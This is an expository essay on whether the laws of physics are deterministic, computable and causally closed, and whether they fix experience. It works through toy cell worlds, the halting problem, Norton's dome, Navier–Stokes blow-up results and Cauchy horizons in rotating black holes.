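# Whether the laws of physics are deterministic, computable and complete, and whether they fix consciousness

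## Determinism, computability and completeness as three separate questions

A common argument about the mind starts from the premise that the laws of physics fix each physical state of the world from the state before it. A brain is a physical object, so the laws would fix everything it does. Experience depends on the brain, so the laws would fix experience too. On this view, a computer could in principle calculate whatever the laws fix, so experience may itself be a kind of computation.

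The argument moves quickly between several claims about physics. Determinism is the claim that the present state and the laws allow only one future. Computability is the claim that a step-by-step procedure could work out what happens. Causal closure, which philosophers also call the completeness of physics, is roughly the claim that nothing outside physics interferes with physical events. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and even if all three are true, it might still be an open question whether physical facts fix what anyone feels. The differences are easier to see in a toy universe simple enough to work through by hand.

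### States, laws and determinism

A state is a complete description of how things are at one instant. In classical mechanics, the physics of moving bodies before quantum theory, it gives the position and velocity of every particle. A law is a general rule that holds at all places and times and connects states at different moments. Determinism means that the complete physical state at one time, together with the laws, allows only one state at every other time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the other states must follow logically from that state and the laws, much as a theorem follows from axioms. The entry also accepts a weaker version that covers only later times, and arguments about the mind rarely need more.

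In the classic statement of determinism, published in *Essay on probabilities* in 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyse all of it. A single formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought the path of a molecule of air was as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the two differed only because of human ignorance. He saw probability as a way of measuring that ignorance.

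The toy universe is an endless row of cells, each either on or off, that changes in steps. In world A, one rule governs every cell: it is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now, and off otherwise. Suppose only one cell is on at the start. After one step, that cell is off and the two beside it are on. After another, those two are off and the cells two places out from the start are on. Later steps can be worked out by hand in the same way. World A is deterministic only in the forward direction, because a row with every cell on and a row with every cell off both lead to a row with every cell off.

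The state has to cover the whole row. Ten cells in the middle of world A do not fix even their own next step, because the cells at the edges depend on neighbours outside the ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of light from Sirius that someone sees tonight. A month ago that light was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system then did not fix what the person would see. A brain is also affected by things outside it, so determinism, if it is true, is true of the whole world and not of a brain taken alone.

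### The halting problem

The idea of a step-by-step procedure got an exact meaning in the 1930s. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described a machine that has a finite number of internal conditions and scans a tape one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves along the tape, and which condition it enters next. Machines of this kind, now called Turing machines, can calculate anything a modern digital computer can, given enough tape and time.

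A real number is computable if some Turing machine can print its digits to any requested accuracy. π and e are computable, but most real numbers and most functions are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that each machine is a finite list of instructions, so one can number all the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions to number this way.

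The best-known problem that no Turing machine can solve is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A general test for halting could settle mathematical questions such as Fermat's last theorem, the example used in *On Turing machines* (Paulson, 2022). One would write a program that searches for whole numbers that break the theorem and stops if it finds some. The theorem is true only if the test shows that this program never stops.

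To prove that no such test exists, suppose a program T could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write another program, Q, that takes the text of a program and runs T to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If T outputs yes, Q loops forever. If T outputs no, Q halts. Now suppose Q is given its own text. If Q halts, T must have output yes, but then Q loops forever. If Q loops forever, T must have output no, but then Q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so T cannot exist.

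*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who likens the proof for the halting problem to an old argument against perfect introspection: if you could determine what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could do something else. Paulson points out that Turing's paper strictly concerns a closely related problem, whether a machine ever stops producing new digits. Both problems are undecidable, which means no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

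World B has the halting problem built into its law. All programs that take no input are numbered. The cells to the left of a fixed mark count the steps, and the cells to the right start switched off. At step *n*, the *n*th cell to the right of the mark turns on if program *n* eventually halts, and otherwise stays off. Every program either halts or runs forever, so each row has exactly one successor, and world B is as deterministic as world A. But no machine can calculate every row, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible for any machine.

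The mathematician Roger Penrose used a similar universe in his book *The Emperor's New Mind*. As klen paraphrases it in the internet forum thread *computability in classical physics*, the universe's state is a pair of whole numbers (*m*, *n*). The next state is (*m* + 1, *n*) if a certain machine stops when run on *m*, and (*n* + 1, *m*) if it does not.

Any finite stretch of world B's history is trivially computable, because some program simply prints that particular string of ons and offs. Turing similarly remarked that, for a sequence much like world B's, one can perhaps calculate any given number of figures, "but not by a uniform process". Only an unending series of steps can be uncomputable in this sense, so no finite set of observations could establish that a universe is uncomputable.

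Uncomputability can also enter through the starting conditions. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (1994) point out in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that determinism does not settle whether the laws or the starting conditions are computable. In World A, for example, if the first row follows an uncomputable pattern, so does every later row, however simple the rule.

### Chance, and causes from outside

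Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, describes a system by a mathematical object called the wave function. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, set out the two rules of the textbook version. Between measurements, the wave function changes smoothly and deterministically, following Schrödinger's equation. At a measurement, it jumps at random to one definite outcome, a change called collapse. The wave function can be written as a sum of the possible outcomes, each with a coefficient, and the Born rule says that the probability of an outcome is the square of its coefficient's size. Coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 36% and 64%. Whether collapse really happens is disputed, and Allori and Bricmont favour a deterministic theory that makes the same predictions without it.

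World C adds ordinary chance to world A's rule. Each cell follows the rule with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. The same row can now have different successors, so determinism fails. Calling world C "computable" would be ambiguous, because the probabilities are trivial to compute but the actual next row can't be calculated from the present one. A computer with a source of random numbers could generate histories typical of world C, but it would reproduce the actual history only by luck.

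World D follows world A's rule, except that something outside the row occasionally flips a cell. This violates causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or that physical causes fix its chances. If "physical" is replaced with "in the row", the claim holds in worlds A, B and C. World C is random, but it counts as closed under the clause about chances because nothing outside the row affects its cells.

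The row in world D is not deterministic either, because the same row can lead to different successors depending on what the outside thing does. The row and the outside thing together might still form a deterministic system. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, has argued that even a full description of the world at one time does not entail the future without an added clause, "and nothing else". Deriving a single future from a physical state assumes that no outside thing exists. An observer confined to the row would have trouble checking this assumption, because worlds C and D both look like world A with exceptions, and only certain patterns in the exceptions would point to an outside cause.

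| World | What bears on the next row | Deterministic? | Computable? | Causally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The present row and a simple rule | Yes | Yes, if the first row is | Yes |
| B | The present row and a law about halting | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | The present row, which fixes only chances | No | Chances yes, outcomes no | Yes |
| D | The present row, a simple rule and an outside influence | Not the row alone | Depends on the influence | No |

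### Prediction and proof

Determinism is different from predictability, though people often treat them as the same. Laplace did not fully equate them, since he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, calling determinism and predictability "simply not logically connected at all" for finite agents inside the world.

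One of its examples is an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Each bounce off the obstacle magnifies any small difference in aim, so two nearly identical shots soon diverge. If someone records only which quarter of the table the ball is in, every 30 seconds, the sequence will look random, but recording the ball's position to within a 2-centimetre square every tenth of a second will show the regularity again. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. If the cells of world C broke the rule once in a trillion steps instead of once in ten, forecasts for any short stretch of the row would nearly always be right.

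Even in a deterministic and computable world, a predictor that is part of that world can fail. Calude and colleagues argue that a universal computer, one able to imitate any other, cannot always reach another computer's result in less time. If it could, it would be able to beat its own fastest time for some result, which is impossible. They also report a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that a complete theory of a person's behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to negate it. He concluded that such a theory exists and that no mischievous person will learn it.

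The word "completeness" causes a different confusion because it has another meaning in logic. A formal system is complete in that sense if it proves or refutes every statement in its language, which has nothing to do with outside causes. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* describes Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable as a key step in showing how pervasive logical incompleteness is. If a formal system proved only truths and settled, for every program, whether it halts, a machine could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until the answer turned up.

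None of this violates causal closure. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional relative of world A, with four rules for switching cells on and off. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, note that some of its patterns, made of hundreds of thousands of cells, behave like Turing machines. Any given formal system that proves only truths will therefore leave open some questions about the long-run fate of such patterns, even though every cell changes only according to the four rules.

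### Adding experience to the row

Suppose now that the row can have experiences, and that at each step it sees red, sees green, or has no experience. Experience supervenes on the physical if no two cases can differ in experience without differing physically. For the row, this means that whenever its cells are the same, its experience must be the same.

Supervenience can hold in random world C. Suppose the row sees red when three particular cells are all on, green when they are all off, and nothing otherwise. Nobody could predict from the earlier rows what the row would see at step 50, but once chance has set the cells at that step, they completely determine the experience.

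It can also fail in deterministic world A. Two runs of that world from the same first row match in every cell at every step. Yet the row could see red at step 50 in one run and green, or nothing, in the other. No cell would have broken the rule, because the rule covers only cells, not the colours the row sees. Two such runs may be impossible, but that is a further claim about how experience relates to cells, and it does not follow from determinism.

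"Fixed by physics" can therefore mean that earlier physical states fix later ones, or that the present physical state fixes the present experience. (If an experience takes a while, "present" can cover a short run of rows.) The argument at the start of this section needs both claims, because it goes from the distant past to today's physical state, and from that state to today's experience.

The claim that experience follows a law over time is different from the claim that the cells fix it. Imagine that in world A the row's experience alternates between red and green, whatever the cells do, and that the first colour is arbitrary. The experience follows a strict and simple law, but two identical rows can see different colours. In world C, with the three-cell key, the cells fix the experience at each moment, but it changes over time by chance.

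Neither claim makes experience a computation. With the three-cell key in world A, a computer could calculate every colour the row will ever see, but it would not follow that the computer sees any colours or that seeing them consists in calculating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that programs can model how rocks, rivers and planetary systems behave, but this does not make those things computers. Computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness whatever material runs it, needs a separate argument. An uncomputable universe would not refute it, either. One could extend world B with a separate stretch of cells that runs an ordinary program while the halting answers accumulate elsewhere. If computational functionalism is true, the right program in that stretch would be conscious.

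## Do classical mechanics and fluid equations fix one future?

In the toy worlds, each rule gives the next row directly, so it is easy to see whether a row has one successor. Classical mechanics has no next row because time is continuous. Its laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes. For instance, Newton's second law gives a particle's acceleration at each instant from the force on it at that instant. A solution is a whole path through time that obeys the equation at every moment. Determinism then becomes the mathematical claim that every starting state belongs to exactly one solution.

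Laplace had no proof of this claim. Mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century that some differential equations have several solutions for the same initial conditions, and Laplace had worked on such equations. According to van Strien (2014, *The Norton dome and the nineteenth century foundations of determinism*), Laplace's determinism arguably rested on metaphysics, and several later French physicists also treated determinism as a presupposition of science. They kept believing in it when they met equations with more than one solution.

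### Uniqueness theorems

For one particle moving along a line, Newton's law has the form r'' = F(r), where r is the position, r'' is the acceleration and F is the force on a unit mass. In the 1820s the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy began to study when such equations have only one solution for each starting position and velocity. He showed that they do if the force has a slope everywhere and the slope changes without jumps. In 1876 the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz showed that a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that, for some fixed number K, the forces at any two places differ by at most K times the distance between them, or |F(r₁) − F(r₂)| ≤ K|r₁ − r₂|.

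Lipschitz's condition works by limiting how fast two paths can separate. We can measure the gap between them by combining their differences in position and velocity. Under the condition, this gap grows at a rate at most proportional to its size, so a gap that starts at size d is at most d·e^(Ct) after time t, where C is a constant that depends on K. Two paths from the same state start with a gap of zero, so the gap stays zero and they are the same path. A tiny gap between different starting states can still become huge, as it does in chaotic systems.

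This covers most of textbook mechanics, including springs, pendulums, and gravity between bodies that stay apart. But some forces don't meet the condition, and even for those that do, the theorem guarantees a solution only for a period that may be finite.

### Norton's dome

The best-known exception is a dome that the philosopher of physics John Norton described in 2003. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, explains that he started with a textbook violation of Lipschitz's condition and worked backwards to a physical set-up. A point of unit mass sits on a frictionless dome. At distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the mass is a height h = (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The sine of the surface's angle to the horizontal is dh/dr = (√r)/g, so the force of gravity along the surface is g times this, or √r. Newton's second law therefore gives r'' = √r.

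The mass starts at rest exactly at the top. One solution is r = 0 for all time, since both the acceleration and √r are then zero. But for every time T there is another solution, in which the mass stays at the top until T and then moves according to r = (t − T)⁴/144.

We can check this by substitution. Differentiating r once gives the velocity, (t − T)³/36, and differentiating again gives the acceleration, (t − T)²/12. The square root of (t − T)⁴/144 is also (t − T)²/12, so the two sides of the equation agree. At T, the position, velocity and acceleration are all zero, so the moving part of the path joins smoothly onto the resting part. The mass could start moving at any time T and slide off in any direction. Newton's laws do not even assign probabilities to these outcomes.

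Uniqueness fails because √r breaks Lipschitz's condition at r = 0. Between the top and a point at distance r, the force changes by √r, which is 1/√r times the distance. The factor 1/√r is 10 at r = 0.01 and 100 at r = 0.0001, and it grows without limit closer to the top, so no fixed K is large enough.

On an ordinary rounded hill, the force near the top is proportional to r. If a ball rolls up the hill with exactly the energy it needs to reach the top, its speed falls in proportion to the distance left. Each halving of that distance takes the same time, so the ball never arrives. On Norton's dome, the ball's speed falls only as r^(3/4), so it reaches the top in a finite time, 2√3·r^(1/4), and stops there. Newton's equation also holds for the reversed motion, in which a ball at rest on the top starts to move.

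Norton argues that nothing has to start the motion at T. The acceleration at T is zero, as Newton's first law requires when no net force acts. There is also no first moment of motion at which a cause could act, because T is the last moment of rest and every later moment has a moment of motion before it.

### Is the dome a fair example?

Some critics object to the shape, because the curvature of the surface is infinite at the top. The philosopher David Malament showed that a mass moving at any speed at the top would therefore fly off the surface. Norton accepts this, but the mass in his example starts at rest. He also points out that textbooks accept worse shapes, such as a table with a sharp edge, where the slope is undefined. His dome has a definite slope everywhere. The same equation can also arise without a surface. A sphere of electric charge with a density proportional to 1/√r pushes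 a test charge away from its centre with a force proportional to √r.

Others object that the dome must be perfectly rigid. The philosopher Alexandre Korolev noted that if the surface deformed elastically even slightly under the weight, it would lose the shape that the indeterminism needs. A dome made of atoms could not have that shape anyway, since matter has no smooth surface at scales smaller than an atom. Quantum mechanics also rules out a mass that is both exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

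Norton grants that his dome cannot exist. He uses it to test what Newtonian theory implies, and a false theory can have implications that never come true. He contrasts the dome with a ball bouncing off a floor, where conservation of energy alone would let the ball pass through the floor at the same speed. Physicists discard that solution because they know independently that floors are solid. Nobody has independent knowledge of a real dome that would justify discarding the solutions in which the mass moves.

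Whether the case is Newtonian at all is harder to settle. One could exclude it by adding a fourth law to Newton's three, and Korolev suggested that physicists had tacitly assumed Lipschitz's condition all along. Norton answered that the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so making it a law might also exclude systems whose solutions are unique anyway. A law that simply required determinism would not help either, because it would not specify which solution is correct.

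Another proposal is to read Newton's first law causally, so that a body at rest stays at rest until a force makes it move. Van Strien finds a similar idea in the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who in 1806 studied a family of forces that includes √r. He called the extra solutions "a kind of paradox" and argued that the particle must stay where it is.

Norton seems to have the better case about the theory, since anyone who adds a law to save determinism has accepted that Newton's three laws do not guarantee it. But the example gives little reason to expect uncaused motion in the actual world. The extra futures arise from a single exact state, and Norton shows that the same equation has only one solution if the mass leaves r = 0 with any outward speed.

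### Particles that arrive from infinity

Determinism can also fail when the forces satisfy Lipschitz's condition for as long as the solution lasts. In 1992 the mathematician Zhihong Xia proved that five point masses, moving only under each other's gravity, can escape to infinity in a finite time without colliding. Four of the masses form two pairs, far apart, with the masses in each pair orbiting each other. A lighter fifth mass shuttles along the line between the pairs. Each encounter with a pair sends the fifth mass back faster and pushes that pair further away. The trips become so quick that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and by the end of that time the pairs have moved beyond every finite distance.

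The energy comes from the pairs, whose members draw closer together. Point masses can get arbitrarily close, so there is no limit to the gravitational energy they can release. Real bodies have size and would collide first, and under relativity nothing can move faster than light.

Newton's laws also allow the reverse of any motion they allow. Xia's solution run backwards begins with empty space, and then five masses rush in from infinity. Philosophers call such particles "space invaders". Norton traces the idea to work by the mathematicians John Mather and Richard McGehee, which the philosopher John Earman brought into the debate about determinism in 1986. Before the invaders arrive, they have no position, so even a perfect list of the particles in space would leave them out. The same empty space could stay empty or fill up. The invaders are a physical example of why Ismael's clause "and nothing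 else" is important, though they are ordinary matter and need no cause outside physics.

Norton regards the dome as stranger than this. Each invader changes its motion only because another particle pulls on it, and the trouble appears only in the system as a whole. The dome has only one mass, which leaves the apex without any change in the force field.

### Boussinesq, Maxwell and the will

In 1878 the French physicist Joseph Boussinesq built a theory of life and free will on equations of this kind. He proposed that where the equations allow several continuations, a "directive principle" from outside physics selects one. In a living body this might be an organising principle, and in human beings it might be free will. Because the equations allow each of these continuations, the directive principle can select one without exerting a force or breaking a physical law.

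Van Strien shows that Boussinesq studied a general family of domes, of which Norton's is a special case. Boussinesq thought that real domes could not behave this way, because of friction and because the surface would sag. He found a pair of atoms more promising, with one circling the other at a distance where the force between them changes from attraction to repulsion. If the force had the right form, the atom could circle for an indefinite time and then leave its orbit at a moment that the equations did not fix.

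The slightest change in the conditions would destroy the effect, and Boussinesq admitted that such a state was extremely unlikely to arise by itself. But his theory needed such a state for every free act, so he argued that the chemical instability of living matter made these states more common, and that organisms could pass on the right conditions to their offspring.

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a more modest idea. In an 1873 essay on determinism and free will, he called situations in which a tiny cause has a great effect "singular points". His examples included a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a spark that starts a forest fire. Van Strien groups Maxwell with several writers who thought that a will might steer the body at such points with a very small force. But this kind of instability does not make the equations indeterministic. Each exact state of the loosened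 rock still has only one future, and a will that nudged the rock would add a force that the physical state did not contain.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied to Boussinesq the same year, 1878. He found it incomprehensible that a mind could change how a body moves without exerting a force. He also argued that the equations are only an idealisation, because real forces act in a rapid series of separate impulses. The true laws would then differ slightly from the smooth ones, as a polygon with a hundred million sides differs from a circle, and the gap in determinism would come from the smoothing.

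Bertrand was guessing about the impulses. But even if the equations were exact, their failure to fix one future would not by itself give the mind a role. The equation r'' = √r leaves T open. Perhaps nothing determines T, in which case determinism fails but causal closure survives, because closure concerns only events that have causes. A further physical law might determine T instead. If a will determines it, causal closure fails too. To show this, Boussinesq would have needed evidence that such states occur in brains and that what happens at them follows what people decide. His arguments about chemistry and heredity did not provide evidence of either.

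### Flows that blow up

Fluids raise a different problem. The state of a fluid is a velocity u at every point of space, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe how it changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the push of the pressure p, the friction between neighbouring layers, which depends on the viscosity ν, and any outside force f. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

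A flow is smooth if the velocity and all its rates of change vary without jumps or infinities. From a smooth start, the equations have exactly one smooth solution for at least a short time. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether this solution must last forever in three dimensions or could blow up, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

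On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a proof that blow-up can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found the proof, and that it had passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* holds for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a limited region. Its maximum speed becomes infinite after one unit of time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

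The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Whenever the remaining time falls to a hundredth, the core becomes about ten times narrower and spins about ten times faster. The core's energy still falls to about a tenth because the fast region is so small.

Finding a force that produces this flow is easy, because any flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever balances them. Keeping the force smooth while the speed becomes infinite is difficult. The simplest version of the vortex would need an infinite force around its core. OpenAI's construction adds ripples there, whose motion carries momentum to the right places and cancels the infinite part of the force.

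*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written proof do not match. This weakens the support Lean gives to the written argument, but the Lean proof still establishes the theorem.

Many mathematicians thought this was the wrong version of the problem, because the force is so contrived. In September, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians had proved the method cannot work without such a force. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster took a different approach and, with heavy use of AI, proved that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force.

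The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in a post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first step was to build, by computer, an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. The second was to prove that an exact solution lies near it. As with Xia's particles, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time. Tao called the general strategy broadly clear but said that the paper still needed a proper write-up.

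The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) reported on 21 November, in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, that the Lean code assumes the numerical profile exists, and that the pair had not yet released the file that certifies it. Blow-up without a force is also settled for the Euler equations. OpenAI announced a proof in September, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a more readable one in November, also with a Lean version.

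Blow-up differs from the failure on the dome because the flow has a single smooth future until the moment of blow-up and no smooth continuation after it.

### One start, several flows

Solutions can continue past a blow-up if they only have to meet weaker conditions. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that, for every starting flow with finite energy, the equations have at least one weaker solution that can last forever, even if the flow becomes rough. Such solutions satisfy the equations only on average over small regions of space and time. Their kinetic energy must also fall by at least as much as viscosity removes, so the fluid cannot gain energy from nowhere. Mathematicians call them Leray–Hopf solutions, after Leray and Eberhard Hopf. Leray did not prove that each starting flow has only one.

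In *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation*, Hou, Wang and Yang (2025) gave a computer-assisted proof that one starting flow can lead to infinitely many Leray–Hopf solutions with no outside force. Earlier results had needed either a force that was singular at the first moment or solutions that did not satisfy the limit on energy.

A proof without computer calculations followed in November 2026. *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts with an infinite series of swirls nested around one point. Each swirl is smaller than the last by a fixed factor R, moves R times as fast and has 1/R of the energy. The total energy is therefore finite, though the speed has no upper limit near the centre.

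The argument that one start can lead to different flows begins with a series that stops at some smallest swirl. Two flows start out identical except for a slight disturbance in that swirl. The disturbance grows because the swirl is unstable. Viscosity then damps it, but by that time it has produced a new disturbance in the next larger swirl, and the process repeats up to the largest. Hou and colleagues choose the first disturbance so that the two flows differ by a fixed amount at the largest swirl at a fixed later time.

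As more small swirls are added at the centre, the first disturbance sits at an ever smaller scale and its energy shrinks towards zero. The difference at the largest swirl does not shrink. It also arrives no later, because the steps at small scales take so little time. In the limit, the two flows start out identical but still differ later. The proof yields a different flow for every number between 0 and 1. All of these flows are smooth at every moment after the first, and each loses exactly as much energy as viscosity removes.

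This goes further than chaos. In a chaotic system, one can delay the effects of a starting difference for as long as one likes by making the difference small enough. Here the delay has a limit, however small the difference. These flows also differ from each other immediately, whereas the mass on the dome may rest for any length of time before its futures separate.

The starting flow in this theorem is already rough at one point. A smooth flow would have to blow up before it could split, because every Leray–Hopf solution from the same start agrees with the smooth solution for as long as that solution lasts. The theorems on blow-up and splitting do not show that a smooth flow splits after blowing up, or that it ever reaches a state like the nested swirls. So the equations have not been shown to give a smooth start several futures, although some smooth starts have no lasting smooth future.

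### The molecules underneath

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a singularity as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid, since no real fluid can move infinitely fast. Predicting the flow beyond that point would require following the molecules individually.

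By a rough calculation, the equations would stop applying to water by about a trillionth of a second before blow-up. The viscosity of water is about one square millimetre per second. If this sets the scale of OpenAI's vortex, and we ignore constants of ordinary size, then one second before blow-up the core is about a millimetre in radius and turns at about a millimetre per second. A trillionth of a second before blow-up, its radius would be about a nanometre, the width of a few water molecules, and its speed about a kilometre per second. That is close to the speed of sound in water, where the assumption that the fluid cannot be compressed also fails.

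Real water may never come close to a singularity. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in January that many mathematicians expected any singularities in realistic fluid equations to be unstable, so that even the smallest change to the fluid's initial state would prevent them. The constant jostling of molecules would cause such changes.

The nested swirls run into the same limit, because no swirl can be smaller than a molecule. If someone could set up a long but finite series of them in water, the large-scale flow that appeared would probably depend on how the molecules near the centre were moving. That motion is physical, even though the smooth description leaves it out. This is close to Bertrand's answer to Boussinesq, with molecules in place of his impulses. Whether the molecules themselves have only one future depends on the quantum laws that govern them, and no theorem about the Navier–Stokes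 equations can settle that.

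## Does general relativity fix one future?

Relativity rules out the particles that rush in from infinity in Newton's theory, because they would have to travel faster than light. What happens at a place over the next year can depend only on what is now within about one light year of it. In general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915, this speed limit lets mathematicians prove determinism for a large region of spacetime. But the region may have an edge, with more spacetime beyond it that the proof doesn't cover.

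Newton's physics takes space and time as given. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, so the laws must also predict the shape of spacetime. A field called the metric gives the distances and times between neighbouring events, and Einstein's equations relate its curvature to the matter present. In regions without matter, they reduce to Ric(g) = 0, where g is the metric and Ric(g) is a kind of average of its curvature. Solutions include gravitational waves and black holes.

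### What a slice of space determines

Relativity has no universal "now", so a state is defined on a slice, a three-dimensional surface that cuts across spacetime. The initial data are the slice's geometry and the way the slice bends within spacetime, which amounts to how fast its geometry is changing. These data correspond to position and velocity in Newton's theory, but they can't be chosen freely, because Einstein's equations also constrain the data on the slice itself.

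In 1952 the French mathematician Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat proved that suitable data have one solution for at least a short time. In 1969 she and the physicist Robert Geroch extended this result to spacetimes in which every path a particle could take, continued as far as it will go, crosses the slice exactly once, so nothing can appear without having passed through the slice. They proved that among all such spacetimes with the same data, one contains all the others. Van de Moortel (2025), in *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture*, describes it as the largest spacetime that Einstein's equations can predict from the data. Its technical name is the maximal globally hyperbolic development, but this section calls it "the predicted region".

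The theorem leaves open whether the predicted region is the whole of spacetime. The region may be part of a larger spacetime, called an extension, that also satisfies the equations. The region's edge is then called a Cauchy horizon. Particles could reach places beyond the edge without crossing the slice, so the data do not fix what happens there. Van de Moortel points out that no principle of relativity determines which extension is right.

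Determinism can survive if spacetime ends. The simplest black hole, which the German physicist Karl Schwarzschild described in 1916, has no charge and does not rotate. Anyone who falls in soon reaches a place where the curvature is infinite and tidal forces tear everything apart. The mathematician Jan Sbierski has proved that spacetime cannot be extended past it, even with a metric that is only continuous. Dafermos and Luk (2017) remark in *The interior of dynamical vacuum black holes I* that the future there, "however bleak, is indeed determined".

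### Inside a rotating black hole

Real black holes rotate. In 1963 the mathematician Roy Kerr found the solution for a rotating black hole in otherwise empty space. It depends on the mass M and a rotation parameter a, which is less than M in all the cases below. In units that make both of them lengths, the hole has two horizons, at

r = M + √(M² − a²) and r = M − √(M² − a²).

If a = 0.8M, the outer horizon is at 1.6M and the inner one at 0.4M. A charged black hole that does not rotate has the same two horizons, with its charge in place of a.

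The outer horizon is the event horizon, and a traveller who crosses it can't get back out. The traveller reaches the inner horizon after a finite time by their own watch. In Kerr's solution the curvature there is finite and the metric is smooth. But the inner horizon is a Cauchy horizon. Gurriaran (2026) explains in *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i₊* that infinitely many smooth spacetimes continue past it, all of them satisfying Einstein's equations. The traveller would fall into one of them without noticing anything odd at the crossing.

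Penrose found a reason to doubt that this could happen in a real black hole. Suppose a companion stays outside and sends the traveller one flash of light every second forever. The traveller receives all the flashes, infinitely many, before reaching the inner horizon. The flashes must therefore arrive closer and closer together, and the frequency of the light rises without limit, an effect called the infinite blueshift.

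Let v be the time at which the companion sends a flash, and x the traveller's remaining distance to the inner horizon when the flash arrives, measured in a suitable coordinate. Near the horizon, x shrinks as e^(−κv), where κ depends on the hole. For a hole with a = 0.8M and a mass of four million Suns, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of the Milky Way, 1/κ is about 26 seconds. If the companion sends two flashes an hour apart, the second arrives with its frequency raised by a further factor of more than 10⁵⁰.

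Faint starlight or weak gravitational waves falling into the hole would get the same boost. In the 1970s Penrose conjectured that this effect preserves determinism. The modern form of his strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that, for generic initial data, the predicted region cannot be extended. "Generic" excludes cases so special that almost any disturbance would spoil them. Kerr's exact solution is meant to be one of these cases, since it describes a black hole into which nothing ever falls.

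### How badly the inner horizon breaks

The conjecture has several versions, which differ in how rough a metric can be and still count as an extension. The strongest version rules out any extension with a continuous metric. A weaker one, due to the mathematician Demetrios Christodoulou, allows continuous extensions but rules out those in which the square of the metric's slopes has a finite integral. An extension without that property cannot satisfy Einstein's equations even in an averaged sense like the one Leray used for fluids. The weakest of the three rules out only extensions smooth enough for the curvature to be defined everywhere in the ordinary way.

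A short calculation shows how one of these versions can be true while another is false. Outside a black hole, disturbances fade roughly as a power of time, 1/v^p. Since v = (1/κ) ln(1/x), a disturbance near the inner horizon is proportional to 1/(ln(1/x))^p. This goes to zero as x does, so the disturbance stays continuous. But the blueshift makes its slope, which is proportional to 1/(x·(ln(1/x))^(p+1)), become infinite, and the integral of the slope's square is infinite too.

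This treats the disturbance as a ripple on a fixed black hole. In the full theory, the ripple's energy also bends spacetime. Dafermos and Luk studied this case for a black hole in empty space, without assuming any symmetry. They proved that if the geometry on a slice just inside the event horizon is settling down to that of a rotating Kerr black hole, at least part of the inner horizon survives. Many physicists had expected a violent singularity like Schwarzschild's to form before any inner horizon could. The metric also continues across the surviving part, so the strongest version of the conjecture is false if disturbed black holes do settle down.

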